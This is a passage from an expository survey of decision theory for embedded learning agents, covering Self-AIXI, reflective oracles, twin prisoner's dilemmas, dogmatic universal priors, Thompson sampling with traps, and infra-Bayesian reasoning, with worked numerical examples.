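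The result also depends on what Death can foresee. If Death foresees only the man's disposition to go to Aleppo 45 per cent of the time, the man escapes with probability 0.495, and his average payoff is 4.5. If Death foresees the journey itself, the man never escapes, and staying saves the cost of travel. The calculation above still gives both acts a value of 4.5, because it treats Death's location as independent of the act. An evidential agent values each act by the payoff it would expect on learning that it had performed that act, so it would stay.

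### Planning one step ahead

Agents that act many times also need beliefs about their later choices. AIXI avoids predicting them by working out the best plan for the whole future and assuming it will follow that plan. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya et al., 2023) defines an alternative, Self-AIXI, which predicts its later actions and plans only the next one.

Self-AIXI predicts observations and rewards with ξ, a mixture over a class of environments, and predicts its own acts with ζ, a mixture over a class of policies, or rules for choosing acts. For each available act a, the agent calculates the reward it expects if it performs a now and afterwards does whatever ζ predicts. It then performs the act with the highest expected reward.

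The best act is at least as good as the average over the acts that ζ predicts, so by its own estimate the agent always does at least as well as it expected to. ζ then learns from the record of these choices. Once ζ predicts an agent that plans one step ahead, adding another step amounts to planning two steps ahead, and so on. Game-playing systems such as MuZero similarly train a network to predict the moves that a search would choose. In small experiments by Catt and colleagues, a practical approximation of Self-AIXI did better than one of AIXI in three environments and equally well in the other two.

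Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's under two assumptions, one of which is that ζ's class of policies contains Self-AIXI's own policy. Adding that policy to the class would change ζ, and therefore the policy itself. This is the same circularity that made the grain of truth problem hard.

A reflective oracle removes this difficulty. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* defines ζ over the class of policies that programs with the oracle can carry out, and lets the environments use the same oracle. These programs can carry out Self-AIXI's policy, just as they can play best responses in repeated games, so the policy belongs to the class and ζ dominates it.

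The same work found a mistake in the original definition, where one formula averages over policies without updating their weights on the act being considered. Suppose Self-AIXI gives equal weight to a diligent policy, which works on any given day with probability 0.9, and a lazy one, which works with probability 0.1. Starting a project today gives a reward of −6, and finishing it tomorrow gives a reward of 10. Starting is evidence of diligence, so updating raises the diligent policy's weight to 0.9. The probability of finishing is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the expected total reward is 8.2 − 6 = 2.2. Without the update, the probability is 0.5 and the expected total reward is −1. Under the uncorrected formula, Self-AIXI would follow causal decision theory about its own future, although the rest of the paper treats it as following evidential decision theory.

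### Sink or swim

The second assumption concerns acts that the agent doesn't perform. Call the difference between the best achievable value and the value that the agent expects, given its self-predictions, the gap. A policy is "sensibly off-policy" if, from some time on,

expected gap after the act with the largest gap ≤ (1 + α) × expected gap after the agent's own act,

where 1 + α is less than 1/γ and γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9, the gap after any other act may be at most about 11 per cent larger.

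The proof uses this condition to stop errors from growing. The gap now is at most s, the improvement available from one step of planning, plus γ times the largest expected gap after the next act. The condition replaces that largest gap with one along the agent's own path, and repeating the argument limits the gap to

s/(1 − γ(1 + α)).

As ζ learns to predict the agent, s shrinks to zero, and so does the gap. For example, if γ = 0.9, α = 0.05 and s = 0.001, the gap is at most about 0.018.

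Catt and colleagues conjectured that the condition holds except in some exotic cases. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objects that it comes close to assuming the conclusion, and describes an ordinary-looking case where it fails. An agent wants to reach a nearby island and is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink.

Suppose each day on the present island gives a reward of 0.5 and each day on the other gives 1. The agent gets no reward on the day it jumps, and none after that if it drowns. Let γ be 0.9, and let values be weighted averages of the daily rewards. If the agent assigns only a 40 per cent chance to swimming after it jumps, the value of jumping is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and the value of staying is 0.5. The agent therefore stays, even though it would swim if it jumped, because once in the water it would see that swimming was better.

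After staying, the best plan from the present island is worth 0.9 and the agent expects 0.5, so the gap is 0.4. In the water, the best value is 1 and the agent expects 0.4, so the gap is 0.6. This is 50 per cent larger, while the condition allows only 11 per cent, and the same is true every day the agent stays.

Meulemans and colleagues state that the condition fails for Solomonoff mixtures, and the island example shows how this can happen. Such a mixture includes one program that always stays on land but would swim if it were ever in the water, and another that always stays on land but would sink. If the programs have the same length, they start with equal weights, and the weights are still equal after ten thousand days on land. The agent learns to predict everything it does, but it doesn't learn what it would do after an act it never performs.

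Planning two steps ahead would solve this problem, because the agent would see that it will choose to swim. More generally, Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents don't need the condition if they plan further and further ahead over time.

But longer plans rely on the agent controlling its later acts. Wyeth considers a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in one room flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI never predicts its own decisions, so it would keep returning to the room with a plan to behave properly this time. An agent that predicts its acts from its past behavior can learn to stay out because it is uncertain that it would follow the plan, and the same uncertainty keeps the swimmer on land.

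### Acts the agent is sure it won't perform

Wyeth's proposal uses one mixture for both acts and observations, a universal prior built on a reflective oracle. At each step, the agent performs the act with the highest expected future reward, conditional on the history and that act. Like Self-AIXI, it plans only one step ahead. Unlike the joint predictor that Wyeth and Hutter studied earlier, the mixture is guaranteed to include the agent's own behaviour among its hypotheses, because a program with access to the oracle can carry out the agent's policy.

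Conditioning on an act means dividing by its probability. The probability of observing e after act a and history h is

ρ(hae)/ρ(ha),

which has no value if the agent is certain that it won't perform a. This is close to Levi's worry, because a perfect self-prediction would leave the agent unable to evaluate the alternatives.

Meulemans and colleagues require a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that every finite history has positive probability. Including one hypothesis that produces everything at random guarantees this, and Wyeth's universal prior also satisfies the requirement. The division is then always possible, but the result may not be very useful.

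Suppose an agent gives probability 0.999 to a hypothesis under which it certainly performs act A and receives a reward of 0.7. It gives the remaining 0.001 to a hypothesis under which coin tosses determine both its act and a reward of 0 or 1. Conditional on act B, the first hypothesis has probability zero, so the agent expects a reward of 0.5 from B, whatever reward B would actually bring. Each time the agent performs A, the random hypothesis becomes less probable, but the agent's estimate for B still depends on that hypothesis alone.

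This also undermines a promising result about self-trust. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent acts almost optimally if it is nearly certain that it will keep following its own rule in the true environment, but has since marked the proof as broken because the agent may undervalue acts that it doesn't perform. On the island, if the rule says to stay and the agent is 99.9 per cent certain of following it, the agent gives jumping a probability of at most 0.1 per cent, and its beliefs about what would follow a jump come entirely from that remaining 0.1 per cent.

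### Playing against a copy

An agent's own actions matter most as evidence when other agents reason the same way it does. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. An evidential agent that knows its opponent is a copy expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

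Meulemans and colleagues also consider agents that don't know whether they are playing against a copy of themselves. Both agents start with the same prior and play many rounds, caring only about the current one. Each assigns probability α to the hypothesis that the other follows the same policy, and 1 − α to the two policies being independent draws from the same distribution.

Write mₖ for the probability that a policy drawn from that distribution defects in each of the first k rounds if its opponent does too. After k rounds of mutual defection, the odds for a copy are α to (1 − α)mₖ, because the copy hypothesis needs only one policy that defects k times and the other needs two. Let q be the resulting probability of a copy, and c the chance that an independent opponent cooperates next. Then

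cooperating is worth 2q + 2c(1 − q), and

defecting is worth q + (1 + 2c)(1 − q) = 1 + 2c(1 − q).

Cooperation is better if q is above ½, which means that α exceeds mₖ/(1 + mₖ).

Suppose α is 0.1, 5 per cent of the policies by weight always defect against a defector, and half of the others still defecting switch to cooperation in each round. Then mₖ = 0.05 + 0.95 × 2⁻ᵏ. Cooperation requires mₖ to be below 1/9, which first happens after four rounds, when mₖ is about 0.109, so the agents defect four times and then cooperate forever. If α is 0.04 instead, they defect forever, because mₖ never falls below 0.05.

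Meulemans and colleagues measure the link between an agent and its surroundings by the ratio of the pair's prior weight to the product of their separate weights. In this example, if α is 0.1 and a policy has weight 0.01, two agents that share it have a joint weight of 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.01² = 0.00109, while the product of their separate weights is 0.0001. The ratio is about 11, or 3.4 bits, and the upper bound on total prediction error in that world is 3.4 bits lower than it would be with separate beliefs. If the ratio is 1 for every pair, the agent's actions give it no evidence about anyone else, and it chooses as an ordinary Bayesian agent would.

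A universal prior gives more weight to worlds with copies because they are shorter to describe. How much more depends on the programming language, and the agent has no time to learn in a single round.

### Embedded equilibria

In a Nash equilibrium, an agent that considers a different act assumes that everyone else's policy stays the same. Meulemans and colleagues replace this assumption with a shared distribution q over possible worlds, which describes how the agents' policies may depend on each other. An agent predicts the consequences of an act from what actually happens if it sometimes performs that act, and from q if it never does. The agents are in an embedded equilibrium if their actual world is among the possible ones and each agent's policy is best according to these predictions.

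Spohn helped inspire this definition. Despite his earlier objection to assigning probabilities to one's own acts, he later developed a "reflexive" decision theory, in which agents model their own decision processes, and a related equilibrium concept.

Mutual cooperation between twins can be an embedded equilibrium. Suppose q assigns probability 1 − ε to mutual cooperation and ε to mutual defection, for some tiny ε. Given that one twin defects, the other certainly defects too, and likewise for cooperation, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1.

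Now suppose the probability ε is assigned instead to the case where only that agent defects. Conditional on its defection, the other still cooperates, so defecting is worth 3 and cooperation is no longer best. Both distributions approach certain cooperation as ε shrinks to zero. Observing two cooperating agents could not distinguish the distributions, although cooperation is best under the first and defection is best under the second.

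Every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium for a suitable q, but the twins' cooperation is neither a Nash equilibrium nor a correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, agents respond to related private signals. These signals can make the agents' acts match, but an agent that ignores its own signal still assumes that the others will follow theirs.

In repeated games where everyone sees all the moves, embedded agents with a grain of truth converge to a subjective version of this equilibrium. Each agent then responds optimally to beliefs consistent with the observed play, but the agents may disagree about what would happen after actions nobody takes. If they all start from the same mixture, they come close to an approximate embedded equilibrium with a shared q. Beyond repeated games, the subjective version allows almost any behavior, because dogmatic beliefs can support any deterministic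 policies.

Wyeth expects evidence from an agent's own acts to affect its play against copies too, but he has not worked out such games and suggests they may need a specially chosen cooperative oracle. He also shows that using one mixture for both acts and observations makes less difference than it seems. With a reflective oracle, programs can combine a separate self-model and environment model into one hypothesis, or split a joint mixture into two. The joint mixture and the product of the separate ones therefore dominate each other. If the two hypotheses from a split each have weight 2⁻²⁰, the product gives every history at least 2⁻⁴⁰ of the joint mixture's probability. A factor of that size hardly matters over many rounds, but it could easily reverse a choice in the first.

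### The causal theorist's reply

A causal decision theorist grants that the twins will make the same move but still recommends defecting. Cooperating is evidence that the other twin will cooperate too, but neither twin's choice affects the other's, and defecting yields 1 more whatever the other twin does.

Deliberation leads to the same answer. If p is an agent's probability that it will cooperate, p is also its probability that its twin will cooperate. Holding the twin's move fixed, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2p and defecting has one of 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p. Defecting is always worth 1 more, so Skyrms's process moves p towards zero from any starting point, even p = 1. Jeffrey's test gives the same result, because an agent that has decided to cooperate expects its twin to cooperate and would gain by defecting.

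The learning agents in the repeated game give the causal theorist another argument. In each world in their prior, the two policies choose independently in any given round, and the agents' acts are linked only by uncertainty about which world is real. After many rounds of cooperation, an agent is nearly certain that both will cooperate again. Its reason not to defect comes from worlds in which its policy defects now, and it is almost sure that it isn't in such a world.

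Meulemans and colleagues show that an agent can also reach cooperation by causal reasoning, if it gives enough weight to the hypothesis that its environment copies its move. The threshold for α is the same as before. But the hypothesis is false, because the other player is a separate agent that moves at the same time.

They give two reasons for building on evidential theory: it makes new forms of cooperation possible, and it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions. The first reason won't persuade a causal theorist, who denies that it is rational to cooperate with a copy of oneself. The second is a practical advantage.

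Evidential theorists answer that twins who cooperate get 2 each, while twins who defect get 1 each. Causal theorists reply that each cooperator would have got 3 by defecting. Both can agree that a designer who writes one program for both twins should make it cooperate, because the designer's choice causes both moves. They disagree about what the program has reason to do once it is playing.

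## Does an agent with such a prior learn to act well?

The swimmer stayed on the island because it wrongly predicted what it would do in the water. An agent can make the same kind of mistake about the world, and planning further ahead won't help. The convergence theorems cover only what happens under the agent's own policy.

Suppose a machine has two buttons. Button A pays 0.3 a day and button B pays 0.9. The agent knows what A pays but has two hypotheses about B. Under the true one, which has weight 0.2, B pays 0.9. Under the other, which has weight 0.8, pressing B breaks the machine and it never pays again. In average reward per day, pressing B is worth

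0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.18,

so the agent presses A. Both hypotheses predicted the 0.3 it then receives, so Bayes' rule leaves their weights unchanged, and they are still 0.2 and 0.8 after ten thousand days. The agent has a grain of truth and has never made a wrong forecast. But it will press B only if the true hypothesis has a weight above ⅓, and nothing it sees while pressing A can raise that weight.

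### Beliefs that are never tested

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, build this fear into a universal prior. They start with any universal mixture ξ and any policy π that a program can carry out. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, but pays nothing forever after the agent first departs from π. The new mixture is

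ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

This is still a universal mixture, because every hypothesis in ξ keeps at least ε/2 of its old weight. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give every observation the same probability, so the odds between them stay at 1 to ε. After a departure, the reward is 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so the expected reward from departing is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. The agent therefore follows π for as long as it expects π to yield more than ε. With ε = 0.01, it would keep following a policy that it expected to yield 2 per cent of the maximum reward.

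Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third bit right. AIXI with a prior that is dogmatic about π earns ⅓ per bit, while guessing at random would earn ½ on average.

The choice of programming language adds at most a fixed number of errors to a universal predictor's predictions of a computable sequence. No such guarantee holds for AIXI's actions. Ruling out machines with long interpreters doesn't remove the danger. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only seven extra bits to emulate the ordinary one. For the ordinary machine to emulate the dogmatic one, the interpreter has to describe little more than the ordinary machine, π and ε, so it can be short if π is a simple rule such as "always press A".

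The same construction undermines Shane Legg and Hutter's proposed measure of intelligence, which scores an agent by its expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses AIXI's own prior. If the measure uses a prior based on a different universal machine, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum, and a policy of doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

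Pareto optimality is a weaker standard. A policy meets it if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Every policy meets this standard, because for any rival there is an environment that gives both policies the same rewards until they first act differently, then gives the original a reward of 1 forever and the rival 0.

Shrinking the class of environments to exclude the mixture doesn't help. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adapts the proof by pairing each environment with a modified copy that penalizes departures from π, and giving the copy much more weight.

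### Any conduct can be an equilibrium

Meulemans and colleagues extend the problem to groups of agents. In a subjective equilibrium, each agent responds optimally to beliefs that its experience never contradicts. They prove that in any multi-agent environment, any set of deterministic policies forms a subjective equilibrium if the agents have suitable beliefs. This holds both for ordinary agents and for agents in embedded equilibria, whose own actions are evidence about the others.

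A simple way to construct such beliefs is to have each agent assign probability 1 − δ to what really happens under these policies, and δ to worlds where the agent departs from its policy at some point and earns nothing afterwards. Conditional on a departure, only those worlds remain, so the agent expects to earn nothing after departing, even as δ shrinks to zero and its forecasts come to match its experience exactly. The policies have to be deterministic because an agent that randomised between two acts would see the results of both.

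In a repeated game with known payoffs, the rules limit which bad outcomes a player can consider possible, but an agent that has to learn its rewards from experience has no such limit.

The result shows that self-consistency is an incomplete standard. If an act has probability zero, its consequences never appear in F(P), which describes only what happens, so the equation P = F(P) doesn't constrain beliefs about them. A group can therefore share a self-consistent prior and still take 0.3 a day forever when 0.9 was available. Giving every act a positive probability makes the equation apply to those beliefs, but the two-button agent shows that the beliefs can still go untested.

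Meulemans and colleagues point out another way an embedded agent can fall into the trap. It may treat its own departure as evidence that it already lives in a world with low rewards. It would then avoid button B even if it knew that pressing B couldn't break anything.

### Acting on a sampled world

An agent can escape dogmatic beliefs by sometimes acting on hypotheses that it thinks are probably false. Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, does this in proportion to their weights. In the version for general environments, the agent repeats three steps:

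1. Draw one hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its current weight.
2. Follow the best policy for that hypothesis long enough to cover nearly all the discounted reward.
3. Update the weights on everything observed so far.

If each day counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the first 29 days account for 95 per cent of the reward. In the two-button example, each draw has a 0.2 chance of selecting the true hypothesis, so the agent presses A for an average of four 29-day blocks before it tries B. The reward of 0.9 from B refutes the other hypothesis, and the agent presses B from then on.

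Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, prove that this works for any countable class containing the true environment. The expected gap between the agent's value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero. To see why, let t be the true world and s the sampled one, let p(t) and p(s) be their best policies, and write V(w, p) for the value of policy p in world w. Late in the process, with high probability,

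V(t, p(t)) ≈ V(s, p(t)) ≤ V(s, p(s)) ≈ V(t, p(s)).

By then, nearly all the weight is on worlds that agree with the true one about what the agent will see. The agent has a lasting chance of following p(t) and of following p(s), so these worlds must also agree about the results of both policies, which gives the two approximate equalities. The inequality holds because p(s) is the best policy in s. So in the true world, the sampled policy does almost as well as the best one.

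The agent may never stop making mistakes, though. In one example, a better route might open on any future day, so the agent keeps checking for it. It makes infinitely many wasteful detours, although the chance that it is on one at a given time approaches zero as time passes.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* applies this result to groups. Each player starts with a prior over every environment that a program with access to the players' shared reflective oracle can produce. The players don't need to know the rules, the payoffs or even that they have opponents, because the game and the other players together form an environment in this class. If they all use Thompson sampling, then for every ε > 0, the probability that a given player is within ε of a best response converges to one. The players described earlier, who always played best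 responses to their beliefs, needed to know the game and play it repeatedly.

The theorem applies only if programs with the oracle can carry out Thompson sampling. They can if the weights add up to 1 and a program can estimate them to any accuracy. Solomonoff's weights add up to less than 1, so a draw may never return a hypothesis, which would leave the agent stuck. The self-referential program Q solved a similar problem for prediction, but it gives only an overall forecast, and Thompson sampling requires the weight of each hypothesis. The result for unknown games therefore requires a different prior from Solomonoff's.

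### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Suppose pressing B does break the machine. A Thompson sampler will eventually press it, because each draw has a 0.2 chance of selecting the hypothesis that B is safe. It then earns nothing forever, while the dogmatic agent keeps earning 0.3 a day.

The optimality theorem still holds, because every policy is equally good once the machine is broken. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion gives an agent no reason to avoid traps, and even requires it to explore every trap in case it contains hidden treasure. The equilibrium theorem has the same weakness, because players who have destroyed everything of value are all playing best responses.

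Regret is a stricter measure because it compares the agent's total reward with what the best policy would have earned from the start. Where traps exist, regret can grow in proportion to time. Leike and colleagues prove that the average regret per step shrinks to zero if the agent can recover from its mistakes and its planning horizon grows more slowly than time. They count an agent as able to recover if switching to the best policy at a late enough time regains almost all the value, however badly the agent has acted until then.

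This condition can fail even when the agent fully recovers from its mistakes. Suppose a mistake leads to ten days without reward, after which everything is as good as before. If each day counts 0.9 times as much as the last, those ten days contain 65 per cent of the remaining discounted reward, even if the mistake happens after a million days. The condition holds if the agent gradually becomes more patient, because ten days then make up a smaller and smaller share of what it cares about.

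Exploration can be wasteful even when it does no permanent damage. For example, an agent might face 101 levers, where the first gives a reward of 0.999, one of the others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. An agent that planned well under uncertainty would pull the first lever for a hundred rounds and lose 0.1 in total. A Thompson sampler that drew a new hypothesis every round would try about fifty worthless levers before finding the best one.

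The choice between the two kinds of agent depends on how likely disaster is, which the agent can't safely find out. Meulemans and colleagues leave open how to explore safely, and how to adapt Thompson sampling to agents that treat their own actions as evidence.

### Two valid oracles

All the players in these theorems consult the same reflective oracle. To see what goes wrong otherwise, return to Ann and Bob, who want to meet in a café or a park. Scale the payoffs so that meeting in the café is worth 1, meeting in the park is worth 0.5 and missing each other is worth 0. If Bob goes to the café with probability b, Ann expects b from the café and 0.5(1 − b) from the park. Her program for comparing the two actions outputs 1 with probability

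(b − 0.5(1 − b) + 1)/2 = 0.25 + 0.75b,

and she goes to the café if the oracle says this is above ½. Bob's program is the same with the names exchanged.

One valid oracle answers yes to both of them. Both go to the café, and the comparison programs output 1 with certainty, so yes is correct. Another valid oracle answers no to both. Both go to the park, and the comparison programs output 1 with probability 0.25, so no is correct.

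If Ann has the first oracle and Bob has the second, Ann is certain that Bob will go to the café, Bob is certain that Ann will go to the park, and they miss each other. Neither oracle has given a wrong answer by its own definition. Ann's oracle is correct about what Bob's program would do if it consulted Ann's oracle, but Bob's program consults a different one.

Playing repeatedly may fix this, because "Bob always goes to the park" is a computable pattern that Ann can learn. But if Bob learns Ann's pattern equally fast, they may switch on the same day and miss each other again. If they play only once, neither can learn the other's pattern.

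Wyeth and his coauthors also defend a shared oracle for self-prediction, where a single agent can naturally use one oracle to model both itself and its surroundings. This case is stronger than the common cultures and parts of one mind mentioned earlier. A common culture could settle which side of the road to drive on, but a reflective oracle also has to settle infinitely many questions that nobody has ever asked.

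The agent can still learn to predict a computable world that uses no oracle, just as it can with opponents who use none. This helps an embedded reasoner less than an agent that observes such a world from outside, because a world that contains the reasoner also contains whatever answers its queries.

Meulemans and colleagues call the agreement that a shared oracle provides "precomputed consistency" and would like to find methods that don't need it. They also expect any practical approximation of their agents to lose the grain of truth.

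### Reasoning with sets of distributions

In infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, "every second bit is 0" is a complete hypothesis, even if the other bits come from something far too complicated for the agent to model. The agent therefore doesn't need a hypothesis that describes the true world exactly, only one whose set includes it.

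The agent gives no probabilities to the distributions in a set. It values each policy by its expected reward under the distribution in the set that is worst for that policy, and chooses the policy with the highest value. It can still put ordinary weights on different sets, and if each set contains one distribution, it behaves like a Bayesian. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe the theory and build what they call its first proof-of-concept learning agent.

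Updating is harder than in the Bayesian case. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent wins $1 if a ball drawn from the urn is yellow. If it isn't, the agent learns this and wins $1 by correctly betting on red or black. Before the draw, planning to bet on black guarantees a ⅔ chance of winning, because 60 balls are black or yellow, while planning to bet on red guarantees only ⅓, because there may be no yellow balls.

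Now the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow. If it simply applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set, red has at least a ⅓ chance but black may have none, so the agent abandons its plan. The infra-Bayesian rule prevents this by keeping, for each distribution, the winnings it expected from the outcomes that the evidence has ruled out. With y yellow balls, the values are

red: (30 + y)/90, black: (60 − y + y)/90 = ⅔.

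A bet on red is still worth only ⅓ in the worst case, so the agent bets on black as planned. But its beliefs now depend on a prize it can no longer win. If yellow had paid nothing, the same evidence would have led it to bet on red.

Aryal and colleagues report that their agent has lower worst-case regret than classical learners in an environment with this kind of uncertainty. They also test it on Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind a second box containing a thousand dollars. The agent takes only the closed box, which they count as the best strategy. A causal decision theorist would object, as with the twins, because the prediction has already been made.

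Reasoning from the worst case does not fix dogmatic beliefs and can make them worse. The Bayesian with two buttons avoided B because it gave the disaster hypothesis a weight of more than ⅔. An infra-Bayesian that puts both hypotheses in one set will avoid B if disaster is merely possible, however far-fetched. The agent can prevent this by leaving disasters out of the set or by giving them a small weight in a separate set, but either choice requires the kind of judgement that a prior normally supplies.

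The theory of learning with such sets is also incomplete. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves limits on regret for an agent that repeatedly chooses between options whose rewards come from sets of distributions. It leaves open when an efficient algorithm can achieve low regret and how to extend the results to problems where actions have lasting effects. The agent that Aryal and colleagues built also handles only problems in which one round doesn't change the next, which excludes actions that could cause permanent damage.
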